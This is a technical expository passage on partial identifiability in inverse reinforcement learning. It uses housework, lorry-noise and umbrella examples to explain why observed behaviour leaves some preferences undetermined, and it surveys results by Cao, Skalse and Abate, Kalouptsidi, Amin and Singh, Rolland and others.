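Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Cao and colleagues show that shaping is the only change to the reward function that leaves a softmax chooser's behaviour unchanged in one known environment. Their version of shaping averages over the situations an action might lead to.

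When a reward depends on an action's result as well as on the action, behaviour determines only the average reward over the possible results (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose a ferry meets rough water on one crossing in four, and passengers can't tell in advance which crossing it will be. Adding 3 to a passenger's reward for a rough crossing and subtracting 1 from her reward for a smooth one leaves the average unchanged. She would book just as many tickets, so her bookings don't show whether she enjoys the waves, which an AI choosing the route would need to know.

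Some outcomes never follow a given action, so behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for that combination. The woman has never rested in the evening and found the house tidy the next day, so her behaviour can't show how good that would be. A robot that tidied for her would spare her the loss of 9 if it comes from the effort of tidying, but not if it comes from her dislike of having her things moved, whoever moves them.

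### What her behaviour does settle

Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given starting point, so the difference between any two policies stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate how much better or worse off someone would be under a different policy, without recovering the reward function. They set $v$ to zero, which makes the reward for an action the logarithm of how often the person takes it. In the housework example, this gives the indifferent version. If the woman is really house-proud, that version misdescribes her reasons but still compares her policies correctly. Starting from a tidy house, cleaning every evening and resting every evening both come to −6.9 in the indifferent version and 3.1 in the house-proud version.

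The same method can estimate what someone would lose if an option disappeared, because she can already do anything she could do with fewer options. It can't estimate what she would gain from a new option such as the robot. Skalse and Abate prove that softmax behaviour determines a person's ranking of all the policies open to her, including ones she would hardly ever follow. They prove the same for a person who sometimes makes mistakes but judges each option as if she would act perfectly afterwards. They say the remaining ambiguity is not a problem for a learner that will use the reward function in the same environment.

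A person who never made a mistake would reveal much less about her preferences than one who sometimes did. Cao and colleagues point out that a reward function assigning the same number to everything would then fit any behaviour. A function that assigns 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to anything else would also fit her behaviour.

A café customer who always orders tea never shows whether she prefers coffee to hot chocolate, but a softmax customer would sometimes order each. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless there is only one situation with only two actions, some pair of reward functions will agree on the best policies but rank the others differently, so perfect choices can't distinguish them. This assumes that the observer sees every action that ties for best. If the person settles on one of several equally good actions, the observer can't work out the full set of best policies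 either.

Mistakes are informative about preferences if more serious ones become rarer at exactly the softmax rate. Skalse and Abate call it unrealistic to expect data to fit such a model. Someone who plans badly may often make serious mistakes.

### Events she cannot affect

Now add the lorries. Divide each situation into two parts: $x$, which her actions can affect, and $w$, which they can't. Here $x$ is the state of the house and $w$ is whether lorries pass that night. Tomorrow's $w$ may depend on today's, but not on $x$ or on anything she does. Let $k$ be any function of $w$, and add $k(w)$ to her reward function. Cao and colleagues don't single out this case, but it takes only two lines to work out what happens to the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$:

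$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(f(x_t,w_t,a_t) + k(w_t)\big)\Big]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(x_t,w_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t k(w_t)\Big]$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because nothing she does affects whether the lorries come. It changes every policy's total by the same amount, so her choices stay the same.

Suppose lorries pass on half of all nights and $k$ is −5 on those nights. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers the total of every policy by 25. If $k$ is +5 instead, because she likes the sound of traffic, it raises every total by 25. She cleans, rests and drives home in the same way in both cases. But if a city system stopped the lorries permanently, she would be better off by 25 if $k$ is −5 and worse off by 25 if $k$ is +5.

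Adding $k(w)$ is a special case of shaping, in which $v$ is the discounted sum of all the $k$s still to come. Unlike other kinds of shaping, it is still possible under the common IRL assumption that rewards depend on the situation and not on the action. In the housework example, this assumption determines how much the woman values a tidy house. Cleaning then has no reward or penalty of its own, so if she cleans on only half of all evenings, she can't care whether the house is tidy. If she cleaned on 71 per cent of evenings, a tidy house would be worth about 1 more to her than a messy one. In the lorry example, the assumption doesn't rule out adding $k(w)$, because if $f(x,w)$ depends only on the situation, so does $f(x,w) + k(w)$.

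This fits a general result that Cao and colleagues prove for rewards of this kind. The reward function is identified up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the next situation whose expected value never depends on what the person does now. An event outside her control always breaks this condition, because what she does now doesn't affect the expected value of any function of $w$.

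The house with lorries has four situations, tidy or messy and noisy or quiet, and therefore four unknown rewards. If tonight's lorries help predict tomorrow's, her choices leave two numbers undetermined, one for noisy nights and one for quiet ones. If the lorries come at random, her choices leave three undetermined, because she has to decide whether to clean without any clue about the next night. Her choices then show only how much she values a tidy house on average over noisy and quiet nights.

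The argument doesn't need the softmax rule. It applies to anyone who ranks policies by expected utility, and $k$ can depend on the whole history of $w$, not only its current value. As with the bolted bookcase, the observer can still learn how $w$ affects the value of things the person does control.

The argument requires that she has no influence over $w$ and knows it. Someone who prays for rain, believing it might help, shows that they want rain. But when the influence is slight, the choice provides little evidence. Suppose signing a petition lowers the chance of lorries on a single night by one in a thousand, and lorries that night would reduce each signatory's utility by 5, so the benefit of signing is 0.005. At a scale of 1, a researcher would need about 160,000 signing decisions just to bring the standard error down to the size of that effect. They would also have to know how much people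 enjoy signing petitions, to within a few thousandths.

### When the other player is an AI

In a game, the other players' moves take the place of $w$. Let $u(a,b)$ be Adam's payoff when he plays $a$ and Eve plays $b$. Adding any function $k(b)$ to $u$ changes the payoffs of all his moves by the same amount for each move of hers, so his best response to each stays the same. If he is unsure what she will do, the expected payoffs of all his moves still change by the same amount, so his best move stays the same. The 2 points added to Adam's utility whenever Eve plays Hawk in the Prisoner's Dilemma are an example of such a $k(b)$.

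People's choices don't always reveal how they affect one another. Suppose ten neighbours each decide whether to light a wood fire. A fire is worth 3 to the person who lights it, and its smoke takes away some amount $c$ from each of the other nine. Everyone lights a fire whatever $c$ is, because going without one doesn't stop the others' smoke. If $c$ is 0, each neighbour ends up with 3. If $c$ is 1, each ends up with 3 minus 9, or −6, and they would all be better off under a ban. An observer who recorded every fire for years could not tell whether $c$ was 0 or 1.

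Suppose the other player is the city's traffic system, which chooses where to send the lorries, $b$, and let $a$ be the woman's response. For each $b$, let $M(b)$ be the payoff from her best response under one payoff function that fits her behaviour. Adding $k(b)$ gives another payoff function that fits equally well, and under that one the system should choose the $b$ with the highest $M(b) + k(b)$. Since $k$ can be any function of $b$, we can make any routing the best by giving it a large enough $k$, or the worst by giving it a low enough one. We therefore can't rule out any routing from her responses to the lorries, however many we record.

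This assumes that the system doesn't react to her. If it moved the lorries away whenever she shut her bedroom window, and she noticed, she could choose where the lorries went by shutting it. Her use of the window would then be evidence of her preferences about the noise itself.

### Deadlines and places she never goes

A deadline can supply some of the missing information about things a person controls. Suppose the woman is moving out tomorrow and doesn't care what state she leaves the house in. If cleaning lowers her reward by 9, she will almost certainly rest tonight. If she is indifferent between cleaning and resting, she will clean with probability one half. Cao and colleagues consider a reward function that stays the same from day to day, with a final date and a known value for each situation the person could end in. They prove that her behaviour then identifies the reward function up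 to a constant, provided that she can reach every situation and that her actions can sufficiently change how long she spends in each.

The lorries fail this last condition. The woman can spend more or fewer days in a tidy house before she leaves, but she can't change how many noisy nights she sits through. On every night, including her last, $k(w)$ is the same whether she cleans or rests.

Cao and colleagues discuss a case close to the lorry case, in which situations follow one another in strict rotation. An example is a nurse who alternates between day and night shifts and has no say in the matter. Suppose her reward is raised by 9 for every day shift and lowered by 10 for every night shift. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss on each night shift exactly cancels the gain from the day before, so her behaviour at work can't show which shift she prefers.

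They also identify two kinds of situation whose rewards can't be fully determined from behaviour. If someone can't reach a situation, the researcher never sees what they do there and can't learn any of its rewards. If someone starts in a situation, leaves it at once whatever they do and never returns, adding the same number to all its rewards changes none of their decisions. The circumstances of a person's birth are a bit like this. Many people are glad to have been born in peacetime, but they could never have tried to bring that about.

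In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) extend this to tasks that end after a fixed number of steps but may have infinitely many situations. They prove that two reward functions produce the same softmax behaviour exactly when they differ only by shaping and by any changes to the rewards in situations the chooser never reaches. Because a softmax chooser has some chance of taking any action, these are the situations that no sequence of her actions could reach.

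Places where nobody has observed the woman leave a larger gap than the lorries do. She has lived through many noisy nights, so a researcher knows what she does on them, and the only missing number is how good or bad those nights are overall. But suppose the city's system could send all traffic through tunnels and leave her district with no cars. Nobody has seen her in such a place, so the researcher lacks a reward for every action she might take there, and the system could not even predict how she would spend her evenings.

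A learner that knows the environment can at least work out, before it has watched anyone, which things it will be unable to learn. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study reward functions that are weighted sums of known features, such as travel time or the number of lorries passing at night. They show that the true weights don't affect which changes in the weights leave behaviour the same. If nobody's actions affect the number of lorries, for example, behaviour stays the same whatever the weight on lorries, so the learner can't infer that weight.

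The main result is that the learner's squared error shrinks quickly, roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. But this error measure gives no weight to changes that leave behaviour the same, so a system could get its measured error almost to zero and still have learned nothing about whether the woman minds the lorries.

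## What goes wrong when a learner fills in the missing values?

A traffic system that hasn't learned whether the woman minds lorries still needs a number for how much she minds them before it can plan their routes. Most methods for learning preferences supply one, often zero, and a wrong number doesn't make the system worse at predicting her trips. The error causes harm when the system starts to use powers she doesn't have, such as routing lorries.

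### The same rewards in other hands

Whether missing information matters depends on what the learner will do with the reward function. Skalse and Abate's test compares reward functions that fit the person's behaviour equally well. If they all lead to the same answer for the learner's task, such as the same best policy in some environment, the learner can safely use any of them. Otherwise, its choice of function can change the answer.

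A robot that can do only what the woman can do, such as one that drives her car along her usual roads, passes the test if she follows the softmax rule. An actor that can do other things is in a different environment, because its actions lead to different situations. Skalse and Abate prove that the test then fails, however small the difference between the environments. Some pair of reward functions will fit the same behaviour in the first environment but be as far apart in the second as Skalse and Abate's measure of distance allows.

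They explain this with a grid of squares. In the first environment the floor is slippery, so a step to the right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for landing on any of these squares, and another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Under both functions, moves to the left get the same rewards with the signs reversed, and moves straight up or down get nothing. On the slippery floor, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both functions, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry floor, a step to the right always lands directly to the right, which is worth 1 under the first function and −1 under the second, so they lead to walking in opposite directions.

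A planner that discounts the future differently from the human has a similar problem. Suppose a traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 can go straight to the coast or stop for a night in a town on the way. If we add 90 to her reward for going to the town and subtract 100 from her reward for leaving it the next day, she discounts the 100 to 90, so the changes cancel and she is as likely to stop as before. With a discount factor of 0.95, a planner discounts the 100 only to 95, so the stop is worth 5 less to the planner. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the stop would be worth 5,000 less, or 5,000 more if the signs were also reversed. Even a tiny difference in discount factors can therefore reverse the planner's recommendation if the amounts are large enough.

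All this assumes that people discount by the same factor for each day of delay. Many psychologists think they discount hyperbolically, with weights such as 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for rewards now, one step later and two steps later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can pay 1 for gym membership, then exercise, which has a value of −16, and then enjoy benefits worth 30. Beforehand the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally can't learn enough from such a person's behaviour to identify the best policy. An assistant would also have to decide whether to follow the person's preference when they joined or their preference at the gym.

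### Which predictions survive

Economists use estimated preferences to predict the effects of new policies, so they need to know when the gap matters. They call these predictions counterfactuals. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which counterfactuals are the same under every compatible reward function. When a policy changes only people's rewards, economists can always predict behaviour if the policy adds amounts they can state in advance. They can also do so if it rescales all the rewards together or raises them all by the same amount. For any other change in rewards, they can predict behaviour only in some environments, so they have to check how actions lead from one situation to another.

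An economist can state in advance the size of a fixed payment to every new firm, but not of a subsidy covering 10 per cent of each firm's entry cost, because economists can't work out that cost from firms' behaviour alone. To estimate it, researchers usually set some other quantity to zero. If they set firms' running costs to zero, staying in business looks more profitable than it is, and the estimated entry cost has to be high to explain why more firms don't enter. The estimated subsidy is then too large, and in a simulation by Kalouptsidi and colleagues the model exaggerated how often firms would enter and leave. If researchers instead set to zero what a firm recovers when it closes, the estimated entry cost is too low, sometimes even negative, and the model can then predict a change in the wrong direction.

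Kalouptsidi and colleagues also studied American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost to switch between uses. An earlier model had set some switching costs to zero. They used resale prices as evidence of what the land was worth to its owners, and rejected those zeros. The old and new models' predictions still agreed on how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But they differed on whether a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause, would increase or reduce planting.

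Predicting behaviour is harder after adding an option than after changing a reward. The same economists prove that behaviour with a new option is predictable only if the option is a blend of existing ones, both in its reward and in where it leads, apart from any known amount added to the reward. For the woman in the house, tossing a coin each evening to decide whether to clean would be such a blend. A cleaning robot would not be, because it would give her a tidy house without the effort of cleaning.

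A learner can predict behaviour correctly and still be wrong about welfare. Suppose it rains on half of all days and an AI could reduce this to 30 per cent. Both umbrella tables predict exactly what the person would carry in the new climate. But under the first table, the average value of the person's best option rises from 8 to 8.8, and under the second it falls from 10.5 to 10.3.

Economists often get around this by restricting the form of the reward function. One common restriction is that conditions such as demand affect a firm only through what the firm does. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that, if this restriction is correct and conditions vary enough, researchers can predict how a change in demand would affect the firm's welfare. The restriction is reasonable for a firm, which earns nothing from a market it has left. A similar model of the umbrella might assume that rain matters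 only by making the person wet. This would give a definite answer about the person's preferences over weather, but only by assuming that someone under an umbrella doesn't care whether it is raining.

Researchers who can't defend such a restriction can ask how far the data narrow down the answer, as Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues do in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The person's umbrella choices don't narrow down their preferences about the weather at all.

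### Setting a payoff to zero

The standard way to complete an economic model is to pick a reference action in each situation and assume its reward, usually zero. This supplies the one number per situation that behaviour does not determine. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong reference values can fit behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about a new environment.

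In the umbrella example, going without an umbrella is a natural reference action. Setting its value to zero in both kinds of weather turns both of the original tables into this one:

| Reference: no umbrella | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 | 0 |
| Sun | −3 | 0 |

An AI that controlled the weather and took this table literally would make it rain every day, because the table shows that the person can get at most 4 in rain and 0 in sun. If the first of the original tables is the true one, the person would get 6 a day when they could have had 10.

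Another researcher might have made carrying the umbrella the reference action:

| Reference: umbrella | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | −4 |
| Sun | 0 | 3 |

This table fits the same mornings equally well, but now the AI would bring permanent sun, by 3 to 0. That suits the first person, but the gardener loses 1 a day. The weather would depend on a choice of reference that made no difference when the model was only used to predict who carries an umbrella.

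Setting a missing value to zero is sometimes reasonable. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, which set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. That is plausible, since someone who has stopped reading gets nothing more from the story. The same reasoning doesn't apply to someone who leaves an umbrella at home, because the weather still affects them.

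### Numbers that nobody chose

Machine learning methods often fill in the missing values without anyone picking a reference action. Maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, looks for the model of behaviour that assumes least beyond what the data require. Cao and colleagues argue that a common version of it implicitly makes the probability of each action depend only on its immediate reward. This is like assuming that the value function is constant, so that every situation is equally good. They conclude that many IRL methods tacitly treat people as myopic, which would mean inferring that a student who spends evenings revising loves revision.

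A learner that fills in the wrong values may still predict behaviour well. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning can fail, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks would correctly predict what they do on 99 of the 100 days.

A constant value function gives an AI no reason to prefer one kind of weather to the other. With the constant set to zero and a scale of 1, the reward for each option is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. The person forgets the umbrella on 2 per cent of wet days and carries it needlessly on 5 per cent of dry ones, so the better option is worth −0.02 in rain and −0.05 in sun. But an AI that compared these rewards would choose rain, because the person makes fewer mistakes on wet days.

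Rawat and Rust describe a later version of maximum-entropy IRL that does look ahead. It adjusts the weights on features, such as the number of lorries, until the model's predicted discounted total for each feature matches the total in the data. Because the woman can't affect the lorries, the predicted and observed lorry totals match from the start if there is enough data, so the algorithm leaves that weight wherever the programmer first set it.

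Many learners also regularise, meaning they penalise large weights to avoid fitting noise. This penalty pulls the weight on lorries to zero, because a zero weight does not reduce accuracy. Rawat and Rust report that even Ng and Russell's early method of choosing among compatible reward functions amounts to assuming that most rewards are zero. A zero weight on lorries treats the woman as indifferent to them, and a traffic system that relied on it would send them past her house to save a minute.

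A neural network may have no separate weight to inspect. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 result that methods which match an expert's behaviour leave values unidentified in situations and actions missing from the expert's data. The network still produces a number for these cases, but that number depends on its design and training, so two networks that fit her trips equally well could rank a street without traffic quite differently.

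### Rewards built to transfer

Robotics researchers have tried to learn reward functions that still work after conditions change. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. One method trained a network to tell the ant's behaviour from an expert's and rewarded the ant when the network mistook its behaviour for the expert's. When the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs, it failed completely, because the learned reward depended on how the ant originally moved. A second method separated the reward from the shaping terms, and with that reward the disabled ant learned to crawl.

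The proof behind the second method assumes that the result of each action is certain and that rewards depend only on the situation. Economists rarely accept the assumption about rewards, because people often care about the effort or cost of an action. That assumption also doesn't solve the problem of the lorries, since a bonus or penalty for noisy nights depends only on the situation.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a reward from experts in one environment and use it to find a policy in another, with different dynamics or discounting. They normalise the reward by fixing its average in each situation under some chosen policy, and say that the reward to be transferred is defined only after this step. The obvious procedure estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the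 plan. Their alternative solves both steps together and removes the leading part of that error. A simulation of sepsis treatment supported the comparison.

With unlimited data, both procedures arrive at the same policy. The improvement is a more accurate estimate of a reward whose missing values somebody has already chosen. Better estimation would only make a weather-controlling AI produce whatever weather its normalisation favoured more reliably. Hao and colleagues also assume that both environments offer the same actions, so their method doesn't cover an AI with a new kind of power.

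### Options the person never had

A learner can also go wrong by misjudging what the person could have done. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a system treats an action as available to someone when it isn't, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it. Suppose a noisy night costs the woman 5, and the city's system wrongly models her as able to stop the lorries by pressing a button. At a scale of 1, someone who minded that much would leave the button alone on only about one night in 150, while someone indifferent would do so on half of all nights. After three nights without a press, the system would calculate that the evidence favours indifference by more than 400,000 to one. A complaint from her would have to overcome those odds, whereas the first good evidence about the noise can replace an arbitrary zero.

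Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of mistakes about choice sets in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. The robot knew that a simulated person valued reaching a goal square at 2, but had to infer how much the person minded lava and long routes. The person picked the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. Regret here is how much worse the robot then did, by the person's true rewards, than if it had known the right set. A negative number means the mistake helped. Each row of the table averages 24 trials.

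| Routes the robot assumed | Where the best route was | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | In both sets | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and others | In both sets | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and others | In both sets | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and others | Only in the robot's set | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's and others | Only in the robot's set | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every row, and the means in the first two rows cancel exactly. When both sets contain the best route, the person takes it whichever set they have, so swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors do no harm on average if they are equally likely in either direction, though single trials could still go well or badly.

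The average in the last row comes largely from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such cases the person's best available route can be the worst one in the robot's set. Someone who has only bad routes picks the least bad one, but the robot wrongly assumes that they turned down several better ones and infers that they like lava and long walks.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. That is good advice when the extra options are worse than what the person chose, but an imaginary power to stop the lorries would be better than anything the woman can do. Assuming she has that power is the mistake in the fourth row of the table, where the robot lists all the person's real options and adds a better one they don't have.

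### Finding the actions in the data

Freedman and colleagues' robot had a record of which route the person took, but most records of human life aren't divided into actions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a system learning from a film of two pilots, where an important action might be a nod or a slight push on the controls. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, the system has to determine whether the blow is evidence of what he values. Ready-made software for recognising actions would build in an answer, and the IRL system couldn't correct it, because it never observes what went on in the pilot's mind. Website logs avoid the problem by recording every click, but they contain little evidence of preferences for physical activities or of the preferences of people who seldom use a computer.

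Michael Cohen focuses on this difficulty in *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for applying IRL outside tidy models. He notes that researchers typically assume a finite number of situations and often don't say how a machine would turn raw observations into a list of what people did and what else they could have done. In the discussion that followed, a researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that this sounded like a dig at the centre's work. The researcher didn't think IRL was nearly complete, expected colleagues who had been there for at least a year to agree, and said they weren't investigating a plan to use IRL to find the one true utility function. Cohen apologised, but said he didn't think he had seen anyone presenting an idea about IRL warn that the difficulty of recognising actions might jeopardise the whole approach.

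A system that watched the woman's street at night would face Cohen's problem at once. The recording might show her lying in bed while the lorries pass. The system could label this as sleeping, which leaves no choice to interpret, or as deciding not to complain, in which case it has to infer what she thought a complaint would achieve. If it wrongly infers that she expected a complaint to stop the lorries, it will count each night she doesn't complain as further evidence that she doesn't mind them.

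## Does it help to observe people in other environments?

A researcher who can't work out what someone wants from how they live now can change their circumstances and watch again. This works well for things people control, and two environments can be enough to determine a softmax chooser's reward function up to a constant. But no number of environments is enough to learn the woman's preferences about the lorries unless she has some influence over the lorries in at least one, so somebody has to give her that influence or make her believe she has it.

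### An experimenter who can change anything

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour can fail to determine a reward function. Representational unidentifiability arises mostly because the zero point and scale of a reward function are arbitrary. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the researcher has tried. Amin and Singh regard only the experimental kind as a real problem. That is fair when studying one person, but a city that weighs one resident's sleep against another's journey also needs to know how the units of their reward functions compare.

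In one of their examples, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. A researcher can find out which by moving the walls. In one layout, the agent settles for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

Amin and Singh's algorithm applies when the experimenter can decide where every action leads. It first pairs up the situations. In each pair, one action keeps the person where they are and the other moves them to the other situation, so their choice shows which of the two they prefer. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best situation. A similar search finds the worst. In every other situation, the person can then either stay for good or accept a gamble between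 the best and the worst. If they accept, the experimenter worsens the odds next time, and if they refuse, the experimenter improves them. The odds at which they are indifferent give the reward for that situation.

This takes few experiments because each one halves the uncertainty about every situation at once. With 1,000 situations, about ten experiments find the best, ten more find the worst, and another ten place all the others to within a thousandth of the distance between them. (An experiment here means learning what the person would do in every situation, not only in those they happen to reach.)

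The gambles resemble the coin toss for the weather that Savage's theory needed. The algorithm can find out whether someone likes rain by offering them a choice between permanent rain and a gamble on something else. Amin and Singh call such a powerful researcher unrealistic, and they also study one who can only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to a simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 for some square. They prove that a researcher who can try several mazes can come close to the best possible strategy by always building the maze that guarantees the largest cut in the range of possible reward functions.

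### One person, many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who has the same underlying concerns across a series of tasks. For example, a driver who wants to park also cares about not boxing in the neighbours' cars. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can offer the person a payment for staying in each situation instead of leaving for a fixed reference situation. The payment at which they switch between staying and leaving shows how much they value the situation. The number of demonstrations needed depends only on how precise the answer has to be, because the learner can again search all the situations at once.

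The learner may instead have to take whatever tasks come. It proposes a way of doing each one, and makes a mistake if the proposal falls short of the best by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Only then does the person give a demonstration. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm that makes at most on the order of $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, where $d$ is the number of unknown rewards. They also prove that every algorithm makes on the order of $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case. If the task never changes, the learner can avoid further mistakes by copying the first demonstration, without ever identifying the reward function.

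A system could drive the woman home every evening without learning anything about the lorries. It might then make a mistake the first time it was put in charge of them. The guarantee limits the number of such mistakes but doesn't prevent the first one. To correct it, the woman would have to demonstrate how she would route the lorries, but only the system has the power to route them.

### How two environments can be enough

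Cao and colleagues prove a similar result for softmax choosers, whose rewards may depend on their actions as well as their situations. Suppose someone has the same reward function in two environments, with transition probabilities $T_1$ and $T_2$ and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The formula for compatible reward functions gives the reward once from each environment, and the two answers must agree:

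$$\lambda \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s')$$
$$= \lambda \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,v_2(s')$$

The researcher knows both policies, so only the two value functions are unknown. With $n$ situations and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ that satisfy

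$$g_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,g_1(s') = g_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s,a)\,g_2(s')$$

for every situation and action. Some pairs of constant functions always do. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of the functions is constant. The researcher then knows one of the value functions up to a constant, and can put it back into the formula to get the reward function up to a constant.

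In the housework example, the woman cleaned on half of all evenings whether she was indifferent or house-proud. Suppose a lodger moves in and undoes her cleaning half the time. If she is indifferent, she still cleans on half of all evenings. If she is house-proud, the disutility of cleaning is still 9 but its expected benefit falls to 4.5, so she cleans on about 1 per cent of evenings.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the definition into a condition on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check before anyone collects data. They generated 100 random examples with 18 situations and 5 actions, and all of them met the condition. So did a grid of 100 squares where steps went in a random direction 40 per cent of the time in one environment and 20 per cent in the other. When people's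 actions affect everything they care about, ordinary differences between environments seem to help a lot in identifying their preferences.

### Why this fails for the lorries

Suppose that the lorries, $w$, follow one pattern in the first environment and another in the second, and that nothing the woman does affects them in either. Take any non-constant function $g_1(w)$ and define

$$k(w) = g_1(w) - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[g_1(w') \mid w]$$

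where $\mathbb{E}_1$ averages over the next night's lorries in the first environment. Now let $g_2(w)$ be the expected discounted total of $k$ in the second environment, from tonight onwards. By definition it satisfies

$$g_2(w) = k(w) + \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[g_2(w') \mid w]$$

Rearranging gives $g_2 - \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[g_2] = k = g_1 - \gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[g_1]$. This holds whatever she does, so the pair satisfies the equation in the definition. Neither function is constant, because if $g_2$ were constant, $k$ would be too, and so would $g_1$, which is the discounted total of $k$ in the first environment. The two environments are therefore never value-distinguishing. Every additional environment also has its own matching function, built from the same $k$.

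For example, if the city cut the lorries from half of all nights to one in ten, a woman who minds them and a woman who likes them would respond in exactly the same way.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function cannot be identified in such cases, no matter how many people a researcher observes. They illustrate this with a walker on a grid where the wind adds an extra step in a random direction. Observing the walker under more wind patterns narrowed the possible reward functions up to the fourth pattern, but further patterns did not narrow them any more. They still could not identify the reward function or tell whether the walker likes the wind, but they knew enough to predict how the walker would behave under any other wind pattern.

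They found the same in a model of a firm whose productivity rises and falls by chance. Observing the firm in two environments did not determine its reward function, but allowed correct predictions in a third where productivity was far more volatile. They could identify the reward function once they assumed it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, none of which depends on productivity alone. If the model allowed for an owner who enjoys boom times for their own sake, the data could not determine how much weight to give that enjoyment.

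### Learners that choose where to look

Recent methods let the learner pick the environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a method in which the learner looks for the environment where its current estimate of the expert's preferences should do worst, and asks for a demonstration there. In one test, a simulated expert walked through a maze to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the same goal, so the learner never found the others. When the learner could move the obstacles, it found all three goals using three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Random mazes were less useful, and some had no route to a goal.

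Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in environments where nobody had observed the expert. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert's performance, their method scored 71 in a maze with new walls, compared with 52 for a method that learned from a single environment. But on a simulated swimming task, directly copying the expert worked much better than either method.

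Choosing environments this way would never by itself lead a learner to find out how the woman feels about the lorries. The learner's expected loss is above zero only where its uncertainty could lead to a wrong action. If none of the environments it can choose lets anyone control the lorries, uncertainty about her feelings adds nothing to that loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the expected loss reaches zero in every available environment, the learner's average reward function leads to the best behaviour in all of them. The proof doesn't cover situations where the AI later has powers that none of those environments included.

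*CRED* (2026) describes a learner that picks an environment, generates two courses of action in it, and asks the person which one they prefer. Such a comparison could include the noise, but the person would be answering a hypothetical question rather than acting.

### Other people's choices

Rolland and colleagues' results apply to several people with different powers, provided they share a reward function. The woman can't reroute the lorries, but the manager of the haulage depot can, so a researcher might combine his choices with hers. However, his preferences may differ from hers, since he may live elsewhere, he answers to an employer, and he may have taken the job because lorries don't bother him. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, also assume stable preferences when they combine data from different settings, and note that without this assumption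 "each measurement would be a separate game".

The data can sometimes show that two people have different preferences. With three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns, so often no single reward function fits both people's behavior. But this check can't detect a disagreement about the noise, because the woman's choices are consistent with any attitude to it, including the manager's.

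Rolland and colleagues also suggest observing one person as their environment changes. If the woman became mayor and rerouted the lorries, the researcher would no longer have to assume that two people have the same preferences. They would instead have to assume that her preferences hadn't changed and that she did so for the sake of her own sleep rather than her voters'.

### When the other player responds

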